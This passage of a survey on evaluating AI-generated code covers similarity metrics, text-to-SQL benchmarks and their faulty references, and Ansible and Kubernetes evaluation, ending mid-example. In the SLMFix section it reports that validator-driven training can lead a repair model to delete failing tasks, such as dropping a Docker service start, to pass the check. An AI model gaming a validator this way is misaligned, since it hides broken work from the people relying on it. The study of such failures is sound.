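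In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) studied decompilation, which turns machine code back into a more readable form. They generated 1,024 random C programs that each print a checksum of the values they compute. A model from Meta decompiled the programs, and a translation counted as correct if it printed the same checksum after it was recompiled. The table covers only the translations that compiled. Its BLEU scores compare the original machine instructions with the recompiled ones.

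| Compiler setting | Correct / wrong | Mean BLEU, correct | Mean BLEU, wrong | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 338 / 228 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Heavy optimisation | 643 / 276 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

CodeBLEU did best on the heavily optimised programs, with a correlation of 0.35, but on the others it was no better than BLEU. Leaving out translations that failed to compile may lower the correlations, since any low scores BLEU gave them aren't counted. But a compiler can find these failures without a reference translation.

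Similarity scores are still used, but in a smaller role. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) uses test results as the main measure of correctness and also reports CodeBLEU and ROUGE-L to show how close the code is to the reference.

### Which parts could work for YAML

Only parts of CodeBLEU apply to a Kubernetes file. Its weighted n-gram score needs a list of reserved words, and YAML has none. An evaluator could list important fields such as `kind` and `replicas` instead, but would need a new list for every tool. The data-flow score needs variables, which a plain Kubernetes file doesn't have. The formula for Match_df would therefore divide by zero, and the evaluator would have to drop that score or make up a value.

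Any YAML parser builds something similar to a syntax tree. But CodeBLEU's syntax-tree score, Match_ast, drops the leaves, which in YAML hold the field names and values, so it treats `true` and `false` as the same, and also `v1` and `apps/v1`. It would lower the score of the example file with the misplaced setting, which standard BLEU rated as perfect, but it would miss the flipped value and the wrong API version. Keeping the leaves would fix this and bring the evaluation close to a structural match.

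CrystalBLEU needs only tokens and a sample of YAML files in which to count them. It would no longer give a model credit for the boilerplate that most Kubernetes files share. However, `v1`, `true` and `false` are probably among the most common tokens in such files, so it could also ignore the tokens that determine whether a file works. CrystalBLEU would still score the misplaced setting 1.00 if the tokeniser discards indentation.

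CodeBERTScore can take YAML as input, though Zhou and colleagues trained separate networks only for Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. They found that a general network performs nearly as well. The final comparison excludes whitespace, so indentation can affect the score only through the embeddings of the surrounding tokens. The Doc2CI study has since applied embedding similarity to build files.

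### Wrong code that is easy to fix

The best argument for similarity scores is that people edit the code a model writes. A program that fails one test because of a missing check may still save a programmer most of the work, but pass/fail testing gives it the same result as a program that solves the wrong problem and saves no work.

In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) had 49 experienced programmers rate generated code. Each programmer saw HumanEval problems with the reference solution and a program from one of five models. They judged whether the two programs were equivalent, how useful the generated one would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct.

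The researchers excluded three participants for hurried and inaccurate answers, which left ratings for 290 programs. The programmers rated all but two of the 77 programs that passed the tests at least "somewhat useful". They also rated 90 of the 213 that failed (42%) at least "somewhat useful". For example, one program for counting even and odd digits failed on negative numbers but needed only a call to the absolute-value function.

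| Measure | Correlation with usefulness rating |
|---|---|
| Programmer's estimate of the effort to fix | 0.94 |
| Passing the tests | 0.62 |
| Edit similarity | 0.48 |
| BLEU | 0.36 |
| Tests and edit similarity combined | 0.70 |

Edit similarity is the share of characters that would not need to change to turn the output into the reference. The combined score is 1 for a passing program and equals the edit similarity for a failing one. Failing programs with low similarity were usually not useful, while those with high similarity had mixed ratings. Similarity was therefore better for identifying programs to discard than for finding useful ones.

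These results support using similarity in addition to tests, and they support edit similarity more than BLEU, which had the weakest correlation in the table. The 42% is not an estimate for everyday use, because Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose more problems on which tests and similarity disagreed. The programmers also estimated the effort without making any edits.

Naik found that CodeBERTScore agrees strongly with edit similarity (τ = 0.72) and suggests using CodeBERTScore to measure editing effort. But this compares one similarity score with another. Edit similarity correlated at only 0.48 with the effort that programmers estimated, less than the tests did.

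Dibia and colleagues' argument applies to YAML when an engineer reviews the file before using it, but not when a pipeline sends the file straight to a cluster, because nobody is there to make the small correction. Moving the misplaced `securityContext` back takes a few seconds once someone has noticed it, but noticing it can be hard even for a reviewer. The programmers in the study had the reference beside the output, which makes such a mistake easier to spot. An engineer who has only the generated file would need a validator to point it out.

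## Database queries: from matching text to comparing results

SQL queries are easier to test than Kubernetes files. A read-only query doesn't change the database, so an evaluator can run the model's query and the reference query on the same data and compare the rows they return. Researchers did this as early as 1996, according to the survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022), but many later evaluations compared the text of the queries instead.

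### From whole texts to parts of queries

Brad, Iacob and colleagues (2017), in *Dataset for a Neural Natural Language Interface for Databases (NNLIDB)*, treated turning descriptions into queries as translation and scored the results with BLEU. They collected 24,890 queries, with descriptions, that users had written for the public database of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and trained a neural network on them. It scored 13.5 on the users' descriptions in the test set and 18.2 on descriptions written by two students. Neither score measures how many queries gave the right answer. The team called the output "almost syntactically correct", but a query with a syntax error returns no rows to compare, so a similarity score was attractive while models were this weak.

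Other evaluators used exact match. *Recent Advances in SQL Query Generation* (2020) explains that this method marks a correct query wrong if it lists the same columns as the reference query in a different order. One remedy was to convert both queries to a standard form before comparing them.

*Spider* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares queries part by part. It contains 10,181 questions about 200 databases, with reference queries written by 11 students. Its scoring script splits each query into clauses, such as SELECT (which columns to return) and WHERE (which rows to keep), and treats the contents of each clause as a set, so the order of items within a clause doesn't matter. The script scores each type of clause separately, which shows where a model goes wrong. A query counts as an exact match if every clause matches, even if the text differs.

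Spider's matching ignores the values in a query, such as the number in `total >= 50`. Yu and colleagues considered structure more important at that stage, since their best model matched only 12.4% of the references on unfamiliar databases. Because matching by parts would reject a correct query with a different structure from the reference, they proposed comparing results as well. They warned, however, that a wrong query can return the same result by coincidence.

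*Text-to-SQL in the Wild* (2021), which uses queries by real users, loosened the matching by giving partial credit for each part of a query that also occurs in the reference. BIRD, a newer benchmark with larger databases of real-world data, instead ranks systems by execution accuracy, the share of queries that return the same result as the reference.

### A table with five orders

Suppose a shop wants a list of the orders that qualify for free delivery, which starts at 50.

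| id | customer | total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 20 |
| 2 | Ben | 75 |
| 3 | Ana | 49 |
| 4 | Chloe | 120 |
| 5 | Ben | 62 |

The reference query returns orders 2, 4 and 5:

```sql
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE total >= 50
```

Three models return these queries:

```sql
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE NOT total < 50
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE total > 50
SELECT id FROM orders WHERE total >= 500
```

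The first query is correct for any table of orders, because "not below 50" means the same as "at least 50". The second leaves out orders of exactly 50, but the table has none, so it also returns orders 2, 4 and 5. The third returns nothing.

| Condition in the query | BLEU | Identical text | Spider's exact match | Same rows on this table | Same rows after adding an order of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
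| `NOT total < 50` (correct) | 0.49 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| `total > 50` | 0.71 | No | No | Yes | No |
| `total >= 500` | 0.84 | No | Yes | No | No |

BLEU gives the only correct query the lowest score, and Spider's matching accepts only a query that returns no rows. Running the three queries on the original table is enough to judge two of them correctly, and adding one row to the table is enough to judge the third.

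Coincidences like this are more likely when the test database is small or lacks variety. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that should select employees with a salary above 50,000 but lacks that condition. The query passes if everyone in the test data who meets its other conditions earns more than 50,000. Many different wrong queries can also pass if the correct result is empty.

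Comparing results can also be too strict. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) notes that BIRD's rule rejects answers that give names where the reference gives ID numbers, or 0.83 where it gives 83%. The rule accepted 54.2% of the answers in that study. GPT-5.4, grading the same answers with the reference in view, judged 73% correct, excluding those it could not decide.

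### Databases that separate near neighbours

Adding an order of 50 was easy because the mistake was already known. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) presents a way to choose such data before seeing any model's output.

Their program first makes many neighbours of the reference, each with one small change, such as a number changed by one, a different comparison sign or column name, or a dropped condition. In the shop example, the neighbours would include `total > 50`, `total >= 49`, `total >= 51` and the query without its WHERE clause. The five orders separate the reference from two of these, because the query without a condition returns every order and `total >= 49` also returns order 3. They don't separate it from `total > 50` or `total >= 51`, but an order of exactly 50 would.

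The program then fills databases with random data of the right types, mixing in values from the reference and values close to them. It keeps a database only if the reference and some neighbour return different results on it but the same results on every database kept so far. The databases it keeps are the test suite, and a model's query passes if it returns the same result as the reference on all of them.

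For Spider's 1,034 development questions, there were about 94 neighbours per reference and 1,000 random databases per database design. The program kept an average of 42 databases per question. Spider's original databases failed to distinguish 5% of the neighbours from their references. The new ones failed to distinguish less than 1%, and most of those neighbours were equivalent to the reference.

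Zhong and colleagues used the suites to check the older measures on the output of 21 systems from Spider's leaderboard. The table shows how often each measure's results differed from those of the suites.

| Measure | Type of error | Average over 21 systems | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider's exact match | Rejects a correct query | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Spider's exact match | Accepts a wrong query | 0.5% | 2.0% |
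| Results on one database | Accepts a wrong query | 6.5% | 9.0% |

The errors increase with difficulty. On the hardest questions, comparing results on one database accepted a wrong query 11% of the time on average, and 17.6% of the time for the worst system. Over all questions, however, one database ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the suites did (τ = 0.98). Exact match also gave a similar ranking (τ = 0.91), but only with a corrected version of the scoring script. The official script accidentally ignored the conditions that link one table to another, and its τ was only 0.40.

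To check whether the suites were too lenient, Zhong and colleagues examined 100 queries that the suites had accepted and exact match had rejected. All 100 were equivalent to their references. The suites need a modest amount of computing time. Building them took about a week on 16 processors, and running the reference queries on them takes 75 minutes, compared with about one minute on the original databases.

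The method can still pass a query that goes wrong only in a rare case, because the program chooses databases by the reference's neighbours, without using the model's query. Random data can also be impossible in real life. For example, a basketball database might record that team A scored more points but did not win, and a sensible query that compares the scores would then fail.

In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that translates both queries into logical formulas and searches for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the results differ. For ten systems, they tested queries that had passed BIRD's own check. Measured accuracy fell by 10 to 14 percentage points, and the system in first place dropped to fourth.

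### When the reference is wrong

The drop in accuracy does not mean the systems were that much worse than BIRD had indicated. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed BIRD's check with queries that the tool could distinguish from the reference query. Klopfenstein and colleagues read these cases and found that the reference query was wrong in 31, the question was ambiguous in three, and the systems were wrong in two.

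One of the 36 questions asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query keeps rows that meet the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. This condition is evidently meant to exclude both values, but the database treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so it excludes only the first. The generated query correctly excludes both. It passed only because the two queries happen to return the same date of birth on BIRD's database, and a stricter comparison with the faulty reference marks it wrong.

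Reference queries are often wrong. *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks* (2023) reported that 33% of the references it re-examined were incorrect, a higher error rate than that of one of the models. Several larger audits followed in 2026.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) used an AI agent to look for errors in two benchmarks, and SQL experts made the final decisions. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 in Spider 2.0-Snow, a successor to Spider. (The Spider references dated from August 2025, before an update that October.) Some of the errors were as small as the one in the shop example. For example, two BIRD questions exclude the end points of a range, but their references use SQL's `BETWEEN`, which includes them.

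The BIRD team published a revised development set in November 2025 after a review by PhD students and engineers. In *SALUS* (2026), Zhou, Colaco and colleagues had checked 200 random questions from the earlier version by hand and found errors in 68. The revision left 47 of those 68 unchanged. Zhou and colleagues then estimated the error rates of whole benchmarks with a program that combines the output of four language models, and corrected the estimates for the program's mistakes. For *MCI-SQL* (2026), ten graduate students spent 15 days checking the original development set and corrected 412 of its 1,534 questions.

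| Audit | What was checked | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Zhu | BIRD Mini-Dev | 52.8% |
| Jin and Zhu | Spider 2.0-Snow, 121 questions | 62.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | BIRD, 200 random questions | 34% |
| Zhou and colleagues | BIRD, revised set (estimate) | about 37% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Spider (estimate) | about 27% |
| *MCI-SQL* | BIRD, original set | 27% |
| *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* | BIRD, judged by GPT-5.4 | 10.5% |

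The rates vary partly because the audits define errors differently. Jin and Zhu also count ambiguous questions and mistakes in the background information that comes with a question. In *MCI-SQL*, students kept a reference if the corrected query returned the same result on BIRD's database, so their count leaves out errors that would show up only on other data. Even experts don't always agree. The two who labelled questions for Zhou and colleagues gave the same verdict on 86% of them before discussing the rest.

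Wrong references distort scores in both directions. *GBV-SQL* (2025) reports 183 reference errors among the Spider questions that its system failed and 62 among those it passed. Jin and Zhu corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions, 48 of which needed changes, and rescored 16 systems. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. Another fell from 56% to 52%, partly because on two questions both it and the annotator had left out `DISTINCT`, the keyword that makes a query count each value only once.

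The systems' ranking on the corrected sample was only weakly correlated with their ranking on the original one (rank correlation 0.32). A sample of 100 questions is small, but before the corrections it had ranked the systems much as the full development set does (0.85). Zhou and colleagues calculate that, with 37% of the references wrong, a gap of less than about five points between two systems on BIRD is not reliable. The top system leads each of the next 20 by less than that. Their calculation assumes that corrections affect each system independently, so the true threshold may be lower.

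Corrections need checking too. *MCI-SQL* also introduces the team's own system, which has the same name, and that system's single-attempt score rose from 72.0% to 77.7% on the corrected set. A rival model, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1, gained only about half a point. The corrections may well be right, but the team that made them stood to benefit from them.

BIRD's training set also contains errors. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) corrected 52.1% of its reference queries, so a model trained on the original set may learn some of the mistakes that are then scored as correct on the test.

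*NL2SQLBench* (2026) recommends accepting any of several reference queries for each question. This helps when a question has more than one reasonable reading, but a wrong reference left on the list still causes the same scoring errors. Better test data doesn't fix wrong references either, because a test suite built around one will reject correct queries more reliably. Other formats have related problems, such as infrastructure checks that test only part of the request and reference build files that are only fragments.

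A practical way to find bad references is to look for questions where several systems agree but the reference differs. Zhou and colleagues' program relies partly on this signal. A simple majority vote of its four language models caught 60 of the 68 errors in the hand-checked sample, but it also flagged 25 correct references, so a person still has to read each flagged case.

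## Ansible Wisdom: scoring automation scripts that are hard to run

Ansible scripts are harder to test than read-only database queries because they are meant to change machines. Ansible, an open-source tool from Red Hat, installs software, edits settings and restarts services on many computers at once. It runs on one machine, the control node, which connects to the others and sends them commands.

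An Ansible script is a YAML file called a playbook. It pairs groups of machines with lists of tasks. Each task calls a module, a ready-made function for one kind of job, and sets the module's parameters. This task installs a server for remote logins:

```yaml
- name: Install SSH server
  ansible.builtin.apt:
    name: openssh-server
    state: present
```

The `apt` module manages packages on Debian, Ubuntu and related versions of Linux. Setting `state: present` installs the package, and `state: absent` removes it. The description on the first line is for human readers and has no effect.

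*Automated Code generation for Information Technology Tasks in YAML* (Pujar, Buratti and colleagues, 2023) introduced Ansible Wisdom, a group of language models that write tasks and short playbooks from natural-language descriptions. The researchers, from IBM and Red Hat, chose not to run the output because a task usually depends on outside resources. To test a task that installs a package on several remote hosts, for example, an evaluator would need those hosts and a way to inspect each one afterwards.

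The test set had 50,580 samples, too many to build an environment for each. References were easy to get because Ansible Galaxy, a public library of community scripts, already contained human-written tasks paired with descriptions.

### Ansible Aware and Schema Correct

Pujar and colleagues used exact match, BLEU and two new measures. Their reason for including BLEU was that the order of tokens matters in Ansible, although some reordering is harmless. The first new measure, Ansible Aware, is a structural match, and its aim is to reflect how much a user would have to change. It works as follows:

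1. Convert both texts to a common form. The short module name `apt` becomes `ansible.builtin.apt`, and parameters in the older style `name=httpd state=latest` become a mapping. Ignore the task's description.
2. Look up each key of the reference in the output. A missing key scores 0.
3. If the key is there, average the score of the key and the score of its value. If the value is a mapping or a list, first score its entries in the same way and average them.
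4. Average the top-level pairs to get the score of a task. For a playbook, average its top-level pairs, with each task scored as above.

Keys that appear only in the output don't affect the score. Some modules, such as `copy` and `template`, are close substitutes, so swapping them earns partial credit for the key.

Suppose the output has `state: absent` instead of `state: present`, so the task removes the server the user wanted to install. The key is right and the value is wrong, so that pair scores 0.5. The package name scores 1, so the parameters average 0.75. Averaging this with the score of 1 for the correct module name gives 0.875.

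The table compares this output with two others. The BLEU scores include the description and use whitespace splitting.

| Output | BLEU | Ansible Aware | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short module name, parameters in reverse order | 0.50 | 1.00 | Yes |
| `absent` instead of `present` | 0.88 | 0.88 | No |
| Extra line `when: false` at the end of the task | 0.81 | 1.00 | No |

Ansible Aware scores the harmless rewrite correctly, which is its main advantage over BLEU. However, it also gives a full score to the task with the extra line, even though Ansible always skips that task because its condition is false. Pujar and colleagues ignored extra keys because a user can delete them more easily than write missing ones. That makes sense if somebody reviews the task before running it.

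The partial credit for similar modules has a related weakness. The `template` module fills in variables before it writes a file, while `copy` writes the file unchanged. If a task should generate a web server's settings from a template, using `copy` leaves the placeholders in the file, but the output still gets partial credit for the module and full credit for matching parameters. Replacing `apt` with the general module `package` loses credit even though both would install the SSH server on Debian.

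The other new measure, Schema Correct, is the share of outputs that satisfy the schema of Ansible's linter, a program that looks for mistakes and poor style. It requires no reference solution. The linter's schema is stricter than Ansible itself and rejects some older forms that still run. Because Pujar and colleagues hadn't removed such forms from their data, some references break the schema. An output identical to one of these references gets a perfect exact match and a Schema Correct score of 0.

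### Rankings that depend on the measure

Some of the Wisdom models, including Wisdom-Ansible-Multi, started from CodeGen, a family of open models from Salesforce, and continued training on Ansible files. Wisdom-Ansible trained only on Ansible files. The table shows results, on a scale of 0 to 100, from before any model had trained on Galaxy.

| Model | Parameters | Schema Correct | Exact match | BLEU | Ansible Aware |
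|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-NL | 350 million | 71.26 | 1.69 | 24.95 | 6.24 |
| CodeGen-Multi | 6 billion | 85.80 | 7.98 | 39.67 | 39.27 |
| Wisdom-Ansible | 350 million | 95.10 | 4.63 | 39.49 | 48.03 |
| Wisdom-Ansible-Multi | 350 million | 96.56 | 7.35 | 46.58 | 54.51 |
| Codex | 175 billion | 88.82 | 13.66 | 50.40 | 55.01 |

BLEU puts Codex ahead of Wisdom-Ansible-Multi by almost four points, and Schema Correct puts it behind by almost eight. Pujar and colleagues suspect from its exact matches that Codex had seen much of the Galaxy data in training. If so, its BLEU score partly reflects memory. On Ansible Aware the two models are level. (The running text of the paper gives Codex 48.78 instead of the table's 55.01, which would put Wisdom clearly ahead.)

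CodeGen-Multi and Wisdom-Ansible have nearly the same BLEU, but Wisdom-Ansible scores nine points higher on both new measures. Among the ten models compared at this stage, BLEU and Schema Correct rank 37 of the 45 pairs in the same order. Four of the eight disagreements involve Codex.

A high Schema Correct score doesn't mean the output matches the request. CodeGen-NL, which was trained mostly on ordinary text, produced output that fit the schema 71% of the time but scored 6 on Ansible Aware.

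Fine-tuning on Galaxy raised Wisdom-Ansible-Multi to a BLEU of 66.67 and an Ansible Aware score of 70.79. Some of its 16-point BLEU lead over Codex probably comes from learning the style of the references, since Codex wasn't fine-tuned on Galaxy and the researchers had put all the Galaxy files into one recommended format. Schema Correct no longer distinguished between versions trained on a tenth of the data and on all of it, scoring 98.08 and 98.00, while BLEU rose from 61.68 to 66.67.

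The averages also hide large differences between kinds of request. The fine-tuned CodeGen-Multi model in this table has an overall BLEU of 66.03. A role is a reusable list of tasks.

| What the model had to write | Samples | Schema Correct | BLEU | Ansible Aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next task in a playbook | 3,441 | 98.75 | 79.66 | 82.31 |
| The next task in a role | 39,628 | 98.35 | 69.41 | 72.93 |
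| The first task of a role | 6,961 | 96.51 | 45.46 | 49.28 |
| A whole playbook | 550 | 93.09 | 22.76 | 23.16 |

Whole playbooks make up about 1% of the samples, so they barely affect the overall score. A model writing a whole playbook has no earlier tasks to copy from, so it has to guess details that the description leaves open, such as which machines to use. The reference contains only one set of choices. A BLEU of 23 could therefore mean that most of the playbooks are wrong or that many are right but differ from the reference, and none of the four measures can distinguish these cases.

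Pujar and colleagues also used BLEU to choose their models. Fine-tuning produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and they kept the one with the highest BLEU score on a separate validation set. Checkpoints of one model are likely to differ only slightly, and BLEU is least reliable when differences are small. It also favours checkpoints that copy the style of the references. Schema Correct couldn't have replaced BLEU, because its scores were already so close to the maximum. Ansible Aware would have been a better choice because it ignores the order of parameters, although it rose along with BLEU in most of the published comparisons.

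### Judging by what users keep

The researchers later studied how people used Ansible Lightspeed, a Red Hat service that uses an extension of Wisdom to suggest a task when a user types a description. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) analysed data from 10,696 users who had agreed to share it, and compared each accepted suggestion with what the user eventually kept. A suggestion counted as strongly accepted if the user changed less than half of it and left the critical parts alone, and 49.08% met this standard.

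Measuring users' edits to suggestions comes closer to the aim of Ansible Aware than comparing suggestions with a Galaxy reference, because the users know what they want the task to do. It also allows for several correct answers. But users can keep a task without noticing that it is wrong, so the score depends on how good suggestions look as well as how well they work.

### Forcing the output to fit the schema

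A program that can check the schema can also enforce it while the model writes. *DocCGen* (Pimparkhede, Kammakomati and colleagues, 2024) does this for Ansible and Linux commands. The system first searches the documentation for the module that best matches the request. The model then writes the task one token at a time, while the system blocks every token that would produce an illegal key. After each line, the indentation determines whether the next key must belong to the module or to a nested group of settings. Before the task ends, the system makes the model add any required keys still missing.

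Pimparkhede and colleagues adopted the Schema Correct and Ansible Aware metrics but dropped exact match, because the keys of an Ansible module usually have no fixed order. They tested on modules that weren't in the models' training data. The table shows the results for StarCoder2, an open model with 3 billion parameters.

| Method | Schema Correct | Ansible Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 4.41 | 5.80 |
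| With the module chosen by the search | 7.47 | 4.08 |
| With the search and the schema enforced | 58.82 | 19.76 |

Enforcing the schema increased legal output more than thirteenfold, but the result still had little in common with the references, mainly because the search found the right module only 36% of the time. When it picks the wrong one, the system forces the model to write a legal task with the wrong module. Schema Correct also stays well below 100. One likely cause is values of the wrong type, since the system restricts keys but lets the model write values freely.

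The starting score of 4.41 is far below Wisdom's 98, but the tests are very different. In most Galaxy requests, the model had to continue a file, while in this test it had to use unfamiliar modules with nothing to copy. Scores with the same name from two papers can't be compared without checking the data. Once a system enforces the schema, Schema Correct mainly measures how well the enforcement works.

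Fu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *SLMFix*, trained a small model to repair playbooks written by larger ones. They rewarded it for passing a validator, for similarity to a reference, or for both. Their similarity score is modelled on Ansible Aware. For each task in the reference, it measures the share of keys that appear in the output with the same value.

| Reward | Passes the validator | Similarity | BLEU |
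|---|---|---|---|
| Validator only | 98.99% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Similarity only | 22.48% | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Both | 94.30% | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Training on either reward alone produced a model that did well on that measure and badly on the other. The combined reward worked better, but the repaired playbooks still showed a common fault of validator-driven training, in which a model can remove errors by deleting the task that contains them. In one example, the original playbook installed Docker, a program for running containers, and started its service, but the repaired version installed Docker without starting it.

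The validator understands only a subset of Ansible, so it may have rejected some legal playbooks. Only 25% of the playbooks from GPT-5.4 mini passed it, but 71% did when the prompt contained five examples. The examples may have shown the model which forms to use.

### Running playbooks in isolated machines

Running playbooks proved practical when evaluators chose tasks with testing in mind. Hassan, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for IT Automation Tasks*, criticised Wisdom's reliance on BLEU and built a benchmark called ITAB. They started with 52,727 Stack Overflow posts, sampled across seven areas of IT work, and kept 126 tasks that were clear enough to test.

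Hassan and colleagues built 733 test cases, each with a starting state and a target state. The playbook runs in a fresh container, and a script then checks the contents of files, the status of services and other settings. They tested 14 open models, all fairly small. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, succeeded on 3.5% of first attempts and had a 12.0% success rate within ten attempts. These models are far weaker than current ones, so the results are better evidence of how much can be wrong with a valid playbook than of what AI can do now.

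In one of their examples, a playbook should choose a set of updates according to the version of CentOS, a Linux system. Ansible stores the version number as text, so the condition has to compare it with `'7'`. The faulty playbook compares it with the number `7`, which never matches. Ansible skips the steps that set the update's name, and the next step fails because the name doesn't exist. Both playbooks have valid syntax. The printed part of the faulty playbook scores a BLEU of 0.87 when the text is split on whitespace, and 1.00 if the tokeniser discards quotation marks.

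Hassan and colleagues also sorted 1,411 failures by cause. Excluding two models whose failures were almost all syntax errors, syntax errors made up 21% of failures, wrong parameters 14%, and wrong machines, file paths and variables 11% to 12% each.

In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested playbooks on full virtual machines running Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which they reset after every run. Six models each wrote ten playbooks for each of 21 requests, 1,260 in total. A playbook had to pass every test on every system that the request covered.

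| Result | Playbooks |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | 42 |
| Failed or never finished when run | 601 |
| Wrong result (57 of these judged by reading) | 283 |
| Correct | 334 |

A syntax check would have caught fewer than 5% of the 926 wrong playbooks, and running them would have caught another 65%. Catching the remaining 31% required someone to specify the correct result.

The share of correct playbooks, 26.5%, is much higher than in ITAB. The requests were simpler, with an average of 1.67 tasks in the reference solution, and one of the models, GPT-4, got 51% right. The pass rate also depends on which errors the test setup repairs. The researchers corrected the machine and user names in each playbook before running it, so it didn't fail for using a name that the test system lacked. In ITAB, naming the wrong machines was one of the most common mistakes.

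Both benchmarks are tiny compared with Wisdom's 50,580 samples, and a container can't reproduce every remote host or network device. Pujar and colleagues were right that they couldn't run their whole test set, but running a small sample would have given some idea of what the reference scores meant. Checks on a running machine can also test for things the request didn't mention. *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code* (2026) adds a scan after deployment with CIS-CAT Pro, which checks systems against published security rules.

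Fu and colleagues used Councilman and colleagues' 1,260 playbooks to measure how well their similarity score predicts test results. They counted 232 passing playbooks, compared with 334 in the earlier paper.

| Similarity to the reference | Failed | Passed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1 | 56 | 89 | 61% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 89 | 89 | 50% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 95 | 6 | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 170 | 10 | 6% |
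| 0 to 0.2 | 618 | 38 | 6% |

With a cutoff of 0.8, the score classifies 84.2% of the playbooks correctly. Rejecting every playbook would do almost as well, at 81.6%, because most of them fail. The cutoff also rejects 62% of the playbooks that pass, and 39% of those it accepts fail. As Dibia and colleagues found for Python, the score is more useful for finding bad playbooks than good ones, since 94% of those below 0.6 fail.

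### Verifying a playbook against a formal request

Councilman and colleagues ran the playbooks to test Astrogator, a verifier that doesn't execute them. They wanted to catch errors that a careful reader could overlook, and they give several examples from the generated playbooks.

The correct way to install the Python package numpy system-wide depends on the operating system. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux, the package manager accepts `numpy`, `python-numpy` or `python3-numpy`. On Debian, only `python3-numpy` works, and pip can't install the package system-wide. Some models used pip everywhere, some used a wrong name on Debian, and some used Debian's package manager on Red Hat. The same token can therefore be right or wrong depending on the machine, which the playbook may not identify.

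Some models made an even smaller error when setting environment variables. The usual method is to search `/etc/environment` for the line that sets the variable and replace it. To set `LANG`, the search pattern should be `^LANG=`, where `^` marks the start of a line. These models left out the equals sign in patterns like this one. The pattern `^LANG` also matches a line that sets `LANGUAGE`, so the task can overwrite the wrong variable. The playbook still works correctly on a test machine that has no `LANGUAGE` line in that file.

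Astrogator checks a playbook against a query that states what the user wants in a form a program can interpret. The query language reads like simple English, for example `install zsh; set default shell for user="dev" to zsh`, and the user is supposed to read the query and confirm it. A knowledge base that the researchers built by hand supplies details such as the package name on each system. Astrogator translates the query and the playbook into descriptions of how they change files, users and packages. It analyzes the playbook using symbols for unknown facts, such as the operating system, so that one analysis covers many possible machines. Astrogator accepts the playbook if it makes every change in the query.

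It accepted 277 of the 334 correct playbooks (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 wrong ones (92%). Of the playbooks it accepted, 80% were correct. This is better than the similarity score's result, although the comparison is rough because the counts of correct playbooks differ. The researchers also wrote all 21 queries by hand, and the language mainly covers files, packages and users.

Many of Astrogator's mistakes resemble those of reference scores. It wrongly rejected 39 playbooks because its knowledge base allowed only one form of a detail that has several. For instance, it accepted `LC_ALL=C` but rejected `LC_ALL="C"`, which has the same effect. Most of the other wrong rejections involved unsupported features, such as commands passed directly to the operating system.

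Seven of the 70 wrong playbooks that Astrogator accepted did more than the user had asked. Some restarted the machine every time, when the user had asked to restart it only if necessary. Astrogator allows extra actions because many are harmless, such as installing a program that a later step needs. Ansible Aware similarly ignores extra keys.

Another 61 would have been correct under an assumption that didn't hold on the test machines. One request was to copy a file from one place to another on the remote machine. None of the 60 playbooks for it passed the tests, but Astrogator accepted 49. The typical mistake was to copy the file from the control node, which gives the right result only if the same file is there. Astrogator can list such assumptions for the user to confirm, but the evaluation skipped that step.

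## CloudEval-YAML: text scores beside tests on a running cluster

A Kubernetes file is easier to test than an Ansible playbook because the cluster can be disposable. Minikube creates a small cluster on one computer, and an evaluator can reset it after every test. *CloudEval-YAML* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used minikube to test files from 12 language models, and also scored the files' text and data. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the pass rates are long out of date, but the study is good for comparing the scores because every file received six of them.

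CloudEval-YAML is built on 337 problems written by hand using official documentation, Stack Overflow questions and popular blog posts. Of these, 283 concern Kubernetes, 41 Envoy, which routes network traffic between programs, and 13 Istio, which manages that traffic across a cluster. A survey of a cloud provider's operations staff found that many write tersely or in their native language, so the team added a shortened version and a Chinese translation of each problem. GPT-4 drafted these and people checked them. This brings the total to 1,011 problems, but they are not independent, because the three versions of each original problem share a reference and a test.

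The references average 28 lines, more than four times the length of HumanEval's solutions. The test scripts average 13 lines. Most run on minikube, and those for Envoy run in Docker containers.

### One problem from prompt to verdict

In one problem, the model receives a Deployment that runs three copies of nginx and must write a load-balancing Service that selects those Pods, exposes port 80 and works in a browser. Under the general instructions, the model must return only YAML and choose the most logical solution where details are missing.

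A shorter version of the paper, which Xu, Chen and colleagues presented at a 2023 workshop, gives this reference:

```yaml
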